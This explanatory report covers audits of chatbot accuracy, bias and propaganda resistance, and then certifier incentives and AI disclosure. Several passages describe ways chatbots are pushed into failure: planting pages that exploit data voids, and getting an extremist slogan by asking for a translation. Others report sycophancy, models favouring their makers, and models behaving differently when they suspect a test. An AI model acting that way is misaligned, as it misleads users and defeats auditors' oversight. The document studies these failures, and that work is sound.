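In July 2026 NPR ran an adversarial test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, such as "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" All six chatbots in the test rejected that premise.

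The testers also put the 30 questions to four search engines and graded the AI summaries that three of the engines place above their links. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts.

| | Results graded | Failed to challenge the false story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (7%) |
| Search engine links | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) |
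| AI summaries | 62 summaries | More than 15% |

The chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, and nearly a fifth of their answers fell in between. For example, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

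The 300 chatbot and search results cover only 15 stories, so they aren't independent. If they were, luck would produce a gap as large as the one between 7% and 15% only about one time in fifty, but the actual evidence is weaker. The search engines also included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. If Yandex produced half of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed only 10% of the time. But NPR's rule was generous to search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, though a user might have clicked a different link.

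Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Bing's mostly failed to. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. For that reason, 7% should not be treated as the chatbots' everyday error rate. The result still matters, because people who have just seen a false story on social media are the ones most likely to ask about it.

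### Five per cent or a third?

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false news claims since 2024 and has often reported much higher failure rates. It draws its questions from a catalogue of provably false claims, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

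In the same figures, the share of responses that debunked the claim rose from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, because the chatbots went from declining to answer 31% of the time to never declining. Whether the chatbots got better overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Refusals also explain most of that difference.

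NewsGuard's results also vary widely between rounds. The failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The June round had about 330 answers, but the monitor uses only about ten false claims at a time. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, the 330 answers provide as much information as about 31 independent ones, and the margin of error is 17 percentage points. An easier set of claims could explain the whole improvement. By January 2026 the chatbots were repeating false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

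Academic researchers have challenged one of NewsGuard's most widely cited results. In March 2025 the company reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with material for them to learn from or find in searches. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the falsehood, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

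All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from the ten questions about narrow or obscure claims rather than the three about widely debunked ones. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

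Later evidence fits the data-void explanation. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked, but only 76% of the others. The fact-checks may have caused some of the difference, but fact-checkers may also tend to choose stories that are already well known.

But propagandists can create data voids. Whoever invents a story is the first to write about it, so for a while a chatbot can find nothing else on the subject. Lawfare describes chatbots repeating a Kremlin campaign's invented stories about Ukrainian officials spending Western aid on villas and yachts. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used the same trick as a test, planting web pages about made-up claims, such as that small aircraft are always red. Riddle concludes, reasonably, that NewsGuard's findings and the academics'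 are compatible. Chatbots seem to resist well-known propaganda fairly well and do much worse on new or obscure stories, so the failure rate depends heavily on which kind the tester chooses.

Some tests count citations instead of false statements, which raises the failure rate further. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) found that major AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite propaganda without repeating its false claims. In the 416-answer study, only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim.

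### Rejecting a theory, then helping it

A chatbot can also state the facts correctly and still make a conspiracy theory sound respectable. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, says three audits found that chatbots catch hostile questions but give way to gradual or sympathetic ones. The audits themselves support a narrower conclusion. One found chatbots that rejected a theory and then lent it support, and another found that conversations became riskier as they went on. The third, NewsGuard's monitor, measures how often chatbots repeat false claims and doesn't test for either pattern.

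The first study, *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), examined nine chatbots' answers about the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people in Norway. Revontulet, a Norwegian firm that tracks extremism, wrote 104 questions in Norwegian and 104 in English, ranging from neutral questions to role-play and hidden false premises. Factiverse, a Norwegian firm that builds fact-checking software, put each question to each chatbot three times and collected 5,616 answers.

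The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%. They were good at refusing blunt requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, but often missed conspiratorial assumptions inside ordinary-looking questions. Several rejected a theory and then credited the "legitimate concerns" behind it, a pattern the researchers call "reject-then-launder". Some refused to write an extremist slogan but produced it when the testers asked for a translation.

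Two AI models, one from xAI and one from OpenAI, graded the answers. Their scores differed by as much as 17 points, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst chatbots. Chatbots from both companies were among the worst performers, so grader bias towards their own companies' chatbots probably doesn't explain the ranking. The firms have not released the full data because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check what counted as laundering. The definition matters because a grievance can be real even if the theory built on it is false, and a test that penalised chatbots for ever acknowledging this would reward evasive answers.

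The second study, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. It tested ten systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each topic, two analysts each played users at three stages of radicalisation: curious, already convinced and ready to act. That made 180 conversations of ten questions each. Both analysts scored all 1,800 answers from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

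The risk of an answer depended far more on the system than on the topic. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180, while the mainstream systems did so about one time in 30. On a scale where 2 means low risk, the mainstream systems' average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Claude was the only one that consistently de-escalated.

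The rise may mean that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, but the questions may also have become harder. Only the first two questions in each conversation were fixed, and the analysts could press harder wherever they noticed a weakness. They could separate these explanations by asking the same chatbot some of the final questions in a new conversation. Follow-up questions can also improve answers, and Caulfield told NPR that chatbots usually give a better one when a user asks them to look at the evidence again.

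Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* points out that ISD measured what chatbots wrote, not how it affected the people who read it. Separate evidence that chatbots can affect readers comes from three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026).

### Flip tests

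A flip test changes one detail that should make no difference, such as a political party, a company's name or the user's own opinion, and measures how much the answer changes. It needs no answer key, so it works even on questions where experts disagree. IatroBench ran this kind of test by comparing the guidance that models gave to patients and physicians.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator collects 100 policy proposals that either American party could plausibly have made, such as a tax credit for rural broadband. A chatbot assesses each proposal twice, in separate conversations. The two questions differ only in whether they attribute the proposal to a Democratic or a Republican senator. The evaluator then blacks out the party names in the assessments, and graders score how favourable each one is, from 0 to 10.

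Suppose the average score is 6.4 with the Democratic label and 5.8 with the Republican one, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 2. The results are

average shift = 6.4 − 5.8 = 0.6

margin of error = 1.96 × 2/√100 = 0.4.

The true shift is therefore probably between 0.2 and 1.0 points in the Democrats' favour, which is small but unlikely to be luck.

The party label can affect the chatbot's scores even if the average shift is zero, because the chatbot might favour Democrats by two points on half the proposals and Republicans by two points on the other half. To check for this, the evaluator should ask some questions twice with nothing changed. If the two scores typically differ by one point when the party stays the same and by two points when it changes, the label is affecting the scores.

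A chatbot can pass a flip test by giving both senators the same bad analysis, because the test measures consistency, not accuracy. The swapped detail also has to be irrelevant to the right answer, since a chatbot isn't biased if it treats "vaccines cause autism" differently from "vaccines do not cause autism."

Researchers have also tested whether models answer differently when the language of a question changes. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese. This may be partly because chatbots learn from or find different sources in each language. For example, when NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

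### Flattery, politics and the maker

Testers can check for flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, by changing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the tool's answer changes to match. A related test compares how often models and people endorse a user's actions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, found that 11 models did so about 50% more often than people. Participants also trusted the flattering answers more, so a company that tunes its chatbot to please users could make the problem worse. Research published in 2026 by Oxford's Synthetic Society Lab found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to give wrong information and reinforce conspiracy beliefs.

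AI companies ran two of the larger tests of political even-handedness themselves. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to argue for each party's approach to healthcare. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, its own Claude Opus 4.1 on 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89%, and Llama 4 on 66%. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But Anthropic's models did not score highest, and Anthropic reported similar results with GPT-5 as the grader.

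OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with each topic worded from five political angles. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It also estimated, from a sample of real conversations, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure includes all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers are political, the rate of bias among those could be as high as 1%.

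Outside researchers have reached a less flattering result. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models. Perceived slant doesn't prove bias, since an accurate answer can suit one side better.

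There is less evidence about whether chatbots favour their makers. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues checked for this in *DarkBench* (2025), a test of manipulative behaviour in 14 models, and concluded that some favoured their developers' products. But a model might favour its developer's product because it is the best one. A flip test could help rule this out by showing a model the same two products repeatedly with the company names swapped.

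### What happens when the questions get out

Once a test is public, developers can train on its questions or fix the failures one by one. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some responses. These changes help people who ask those questions, but repeating the test with the same 30 questions would probably exaggerate how much the products had improved.

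Companies can also choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. If all 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would typically score about two standard errors above their true level.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour with the public.

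Testers usually guard against leaks by keeping their questions secret and replacing them regularly. As NewsGuard's monitor shows, outsiders then cannot judge whether the questions are fair, and new questions make it hard to tell whether the chatbots changed or the test did. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing questions once they retire them and reusing a third of the secret ones in the next round for comparison. Even then, a developer could find the test questions in its own logs, since testers have to send them to its chatbot.

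Publishing results for each product and each kind of attack also helps. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* found that one product refused an attack almost every time and another answered the same attack about two times in three. An update to Gemini left its overall failure rate roughly unchanged but made some harms more common and others less so.

These tests don't show how often people run into such failures. Measuring that takes a sample of real conversations. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* called on AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Companies would have to protect users' privacy, and outsiders would need some way to check that the companies hadn't skewed the sample. The sample would also have to be large. If one question in 10,000 is about an invented story and the chatbot gets 60% of those wrong, an auditor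 needs about 50,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would produce 60,000 such failures.

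## What rating agencies and certifiers show about outside vetting

Few people will read an accuracy audit or adversarial test results before choosing a chatbot, but more might look for a certifier's seal. People have relied on certifiers for more than a century to assess products from bonds to toasters. Certifiers' rules and results vary widely, and comparing them gives some idea of the rules an AI certifier would need.

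### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. AAA is the best grade, and investors call the weakest grades junk. Investors used to buy the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

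Under this "issuer-pays" system, an issuer can show a planned security to several agencies, hear what grade each would give it and hire the most generous. Shopping for ratings in this way inflates the published ones even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security AAA. An issuer that has to use one agency gets an undeserved AAA 20% of the time. An issuer that can consult all three and publish the best result gets one

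1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the time.

The best-known failure of issuer-pays involved mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices, and holders of the top slices were paid first. That made the top slices safer than the loans themselves, and agencies typically gave AAA to 80–95% of a pool of risky mortgages. Banks then bundled lower slices into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and agencies rated much of those AAA too. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

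When homeowners began to default, the ratings collapsed. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, had each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded hundreds within a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings about more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

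Downgrades are an imperfect test of whether a rating was wrong, because a downgrade is only an agency changing its own opinion. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments instead and found that AAA mortgage securities without government backing had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is a bad result for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, but much milder than the downgrades suggest. Losses on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were far worse.

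The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the rating failures on inaccurate models and too few staff, as well as on the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from banks. An honest agency with a bad model of house prices would therefore have failed too. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the commission that in early 2007 Moody's, where he was a senior manager, believed its mortgage securities had sufficient protection against losses. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that internal documents showed both agencies had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market. There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade CDO slices that had only one rater, as would be expected if some issuers had found only one agency willing to give the grade they wanted.

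### Does reputation keep raters honest?

Defenders of the issuer-pays model reply that investors will ignore an agency they don't trust, and issuers won't pay for ratings that investors ignore, so an agency should guard its reputation. The strength of this incentive depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. Suppose lenient ratings bring in an extra $500 million a year, and exposure would destroy a business worth $10 billion. Leniency then loses money only if the chance of exposure is above 5% a year. If only a nationwide housing crash would expose it, and one comes every 30 years, the chance is about 3% a year, which is too low to make leniency unprofitable.

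The financial temptation was large. The combined revenue of the three biggest rating agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest rating agencies let business interests influence their ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged collateralized debt obligations more accurately than a team with closer ties to the business side, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

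More competition among rating agencies may make their ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

A certifier can still lose business when its reputation suffers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost many of its clients within months of the Enron scandal, although a criminal indictment hastened its end. But Moody's and S&P survived the 2008 financial crisis and still dominate their market. One reason may be that regulations had limited some institutions to buying securities with good ratings, so issuers needed a rating whether or not anybody trusted it.

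In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the first rater of each complex security, which would have made it much harder to shop for favorable ratings. The final law only ordered a study of the idea. As Insurance Journal reported, the law did little to change who pays for ratings. The Senate investigators also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, to rank them by accuracy. The SEC requires the agencies to publish default statistics but does not rank them.

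### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on auditors with the same conflict of interest as Wall Street's rating agencies. Nobody has run one on the agencies themselves. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times to measure air and water pollution. The factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (then $480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

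Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
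4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the back-checks found in both groups. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, worked out from their estimates:

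| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, 44% of readings were really over the limit, so auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations. Under the new rules they hid about one in seven.

The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old rules were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading in that range passes without looking implausibly low. The new rules cut the auditors' share to 39%, so some auditors were probably still inventing numbers.

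Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raise the average effect. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers think those readings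 were genuine.

The four changes were tested as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers argue that the changes work best in combination. Back-checks alone are a weak incentive if auditors still have to win the next contract, because a "reputation for leniency" remains valuable. With only random assignment, a factory could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checks.

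The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors will tell the truth more often under different rules. Those rules would be harder to apply to AI in one respect, because any competent laboratory can repeat a water test, whereas graders can disagree about whether an answer is misleading. Auditors in Gujarat also booked their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day. A developer that recognised an auditor's account could similarly improve its tool's answers during the audit.

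### Certifiers that work differently

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests electrical products. American insurers backed it from the 1890s, when they were paying for fires caused by faulty wiring. Manufacturers now pay for the tests and can choose a rival laboratory, as issuers can with credit ratings, yet UL has had no failure comparable to that of the rating agencies in 2008. It tests against published standards and makes surprise visits to factories after certifying a product. Product fires also expose UL's mistakes much sooner than a housing crash exposes bad credit ratings.

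Certifiers may also be more careful if people can sue them. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in a new pair of shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. Credit agencies have long argued that their ratings are opinions protected by free-speech law. S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims over its mortgage ratings, but only in 2015, years after it issued them.

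Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, avoids the conflict of interest by buying products anonymously in shops, taking no advertising and getting much of its money from subscribers. This independence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In 2007 it reported that most of the infant car seats it had crash-tested failed badly. It withdrew the report within weeks, after government engineers found that its side-impact test, meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles an hour, was closer to one at 70.

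The International Fact-Checking Network vets fact-checking organisations. Its code requires them to be non-partisan, to disclose their sources, funding and methods, and to correct their errors openly. The network assigns an outside assessor to review each applicant, and members have to renew their status. The assessor looks at how an organisation works but does not re-check a sample of its verdicts, so membership is only indirect evidence that the verdicts are right.

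A lax certification can be worse than none. TRUSTe sold websites a seal for good privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from buying one. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

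| Certifier | Who pays | Who picks the certifier or auditor | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Issuer | Issuer | The agency reviews its own ratings |
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Almost none |
| Gujarat, new rules | Central fund | Chance | Outsiders repeat 20% of readings |
| UL | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Surprise factory visits |
| Consumer Reports | Mostly subscribers and donors | Nobody, as it chooses what to test | Buys and tests new models |
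| Fact-checking network | Applicants and donors | The network | Periodic renewal |

The example of UL, the product-safety certifier, suggests that a certifier can take money from the companies it vets and still do a decent job if its standard is clear, somebody re-tests, and failures soon become visible. Vetting of AI answers to factual questions could meet the first two conditions, but wrong answers often go unnoticed.

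### NewsGuard's ratings

NewsGuard, whose adversarial tests of chatbots came up earlier, began by certifying news sites. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering information responsibly. The other criteria include correcting errors, separating news from opinion, and disclosing who owns the site. A site that scores below 60 gets a warning.

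Because NewsGuard adds up points across its criteria, a site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other criterion would score 78, which NewsGuard labels "generally credible". Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but Karnatak and colleagues' rule that strength in one quality can't make up for failure in another would prevent that rating even if it didn't.

The news sites that NewsGuard rates do not pay for their ratings, so it avoids the credit agencies' conflict of interest. Its customers include advertisers, technology companies and AI developers that license its data. This creates a smaller conflict when NewsGuard tests chatbots whose makers could be customers.

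*High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally agreed. This agreement makes random error less of a concern, but it is weaker evidence against bias because the experts may share assumptions, much as one expert follows another in Goldman's example.

NewsGuard's ratings have little effect on ordinary readers. *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects on News Diet Quality and Fail to Reduce Misperceptions* (Aslett et al., 2022) reports an experiment that surveyed 3,337 Americans and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. The researchers randomly encouraged some participants to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which shows its ratings next to links. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people visited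 or correct their false beliefs, though they may have improved the news diets of people who had been reading the least reliable news. A certifier can have far more influence through companies that use its ratings automatically, such as advertisers deciding which sites to fund.

That influence is also why NewsGuard has powerful critics. Conservatives point out that right-leaning sites get lower scores on average. This could be because the ratings are biased or because the sites are less careful about facts, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. A better test would be to remove the names from a sample of articles and have people with different politics apply the nine criteria to them. NewsGuard says it has faced false charges of bias from both sides, including a defamation suit from the left-wing Consortium News that a court dismissed.

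### The dispute with American regulators

In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become chairman of the FTC, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the investigation was retaliation for its journalism, which the FTC denies.

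The FTC also went after the advertising agencies through which NewsGuard's ratings reach advertisers. It alleges that the big agencies illegally agreed on a common standard for keeping advertisements away from "misinformation", and that firms like NewsGuard used this to cut off money from disfavoured political views. When Havas agreed to a settlement order, the FTC announced that all six of the largest agencies were now under such orders. MediaPost's *FTC* quotes NewsGuard's reply that it doesn't work with the three agencies that settled in April and that its standards are non-partisan.

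According to Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*, the orders bar agencies from relying on lists of good or bad publishers that use forbidden criteria, unless a particular advertiser expressly asks for one. These criteria include "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which is close to what NewsGuard rates. An outside monitor will supervise the agencies for five years.

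The concern behind the FTC's case is reasonable. If every agency uses the same standard, a site can lose most of its advertising because of one rater's mistake and have no other agency to turn to. But besides breaking up an agreement between competitors, the orders also restrict what each agency may do alone.

The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, saying the settlements had made it unnecessary. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the lawsuit continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm at a hearing in early October. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

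Whoever wins, NewsGuard has lost time and money to the dispute, which would make a sensible organisation hesitate to grade chatbots on contested topics. An AI certifier that took no money from the companies it rates would still be vulnerable to a government that dislikes its grades.

### Audits of AI companies

Outside auditing of AI companies is developing quickly, but mostly for safety. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models but does not plan to do the audits itself. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they monitor the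 company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state to require this (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, they will be in the same position as Gujarat's factories under the old rules. A state agency could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors, or at least by having a second firm repeat part of each audit.

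Passing a safety audit would be little evidence that a chatbot answers questions correctly, just as UL's mark on a toaster is no evidence that it toasts well. Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers their procedures, not their products' error rates. Full Fact's benchmark and the other accuracy audits do measure answers, but no certifier seems to award a widely recognised seal to general-purpose chatbots based on such results.

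The law covers accuracy mainly when a company makes claims about it, so a company that never advertises an accuracy figure faces little risk of a case like the FTC's 2025 action against Workado. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the tool had scored 53% in a test on general text.

The FTC may be moving further into judging answers themselves. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that companies have marketed their tools as giving the best answer they can, so secretly steering a tool away from a correct answer can break that promise. Ordinary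 mistakes would not automatically be illegal, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The policy would therefore do little about a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time without deliberate steering.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the arbiter of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also fears that vague rules would let officials pressure companies informally. The objection is strongest for contested political questions, since a regulator that checks whether a chatbot gives the right voting deadline has much less room to favour its own side.

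### Who audits the auditors?

Somebody has to check the certifiers as well. After Enron, Congress set up a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but investors could not have spotted the problem by reading the audit reports.

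A second layer of checkers can remove most of the need for further layers if it has different incentives from the first. Gujarat's engineering colleges could not audit those factories themselves, so they had no contracts to win by being lenient. The second layer often needs to check only a small sample. If an auditor grades 300 chatbot answers and wrongly passes 5% of them, a second team that regrades a random 60 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. The auditor would have to save every answer verbatim, because the chatbot may answer differently the next day.

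Certifiers can also build track records, because a grade is a kind of forecast that outsiders can score if the certifier states what the grade means. Suppose an "A" means that a tool errs on at most 2% of a defined set of questions, and a rival tester finds eight errors in 100 random questions from that set. A tool that deserved its A would do that badly in only about one in a thousand such tests.

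## Disclosure of instructions, ownership and editorial policy

Auditors and certifiers mostly judge a chatbot by its answers. Its maker can also disclose how the chatbot produces them, much as a newspaper can publish its owners' names and its editorial policy. At least seven layers shape an answer, and disclosing each would reveal something different.

| Layer | What it is | What disclosure would reveal |
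|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learned from | Which sources and languages dominate |
| Training goals | The kinds of answers that training rewarded | Whether pleasing users counted for more than accuracy |
| Behaviour policy | A document describing how the model should behave | The standard the company has set itself |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message | Orders about particular topics, and recent changes |
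| Search sources | The pages the tool can look up | Missing publishers, and those the company pays |
| Ranking | The order in which the tool considers those pages | Whether partners or the owner's own sites come first |
| Advertising | Payment for appearing in or beside answers | Who pays, and for what |

A company can slant answers through any of these layers. If a drug company owned a chatbot, its search system might leave out every page critical of the company's painkiller, even if the system prompt never mentioned the drug. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a draft US government contract clause that would forbid slanting a model through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or other settings.

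System prompts have had the most attention, partly because a company can change one in minutes without retraining the model. In 2025, such changes caused serious problems with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Four faults in Grok

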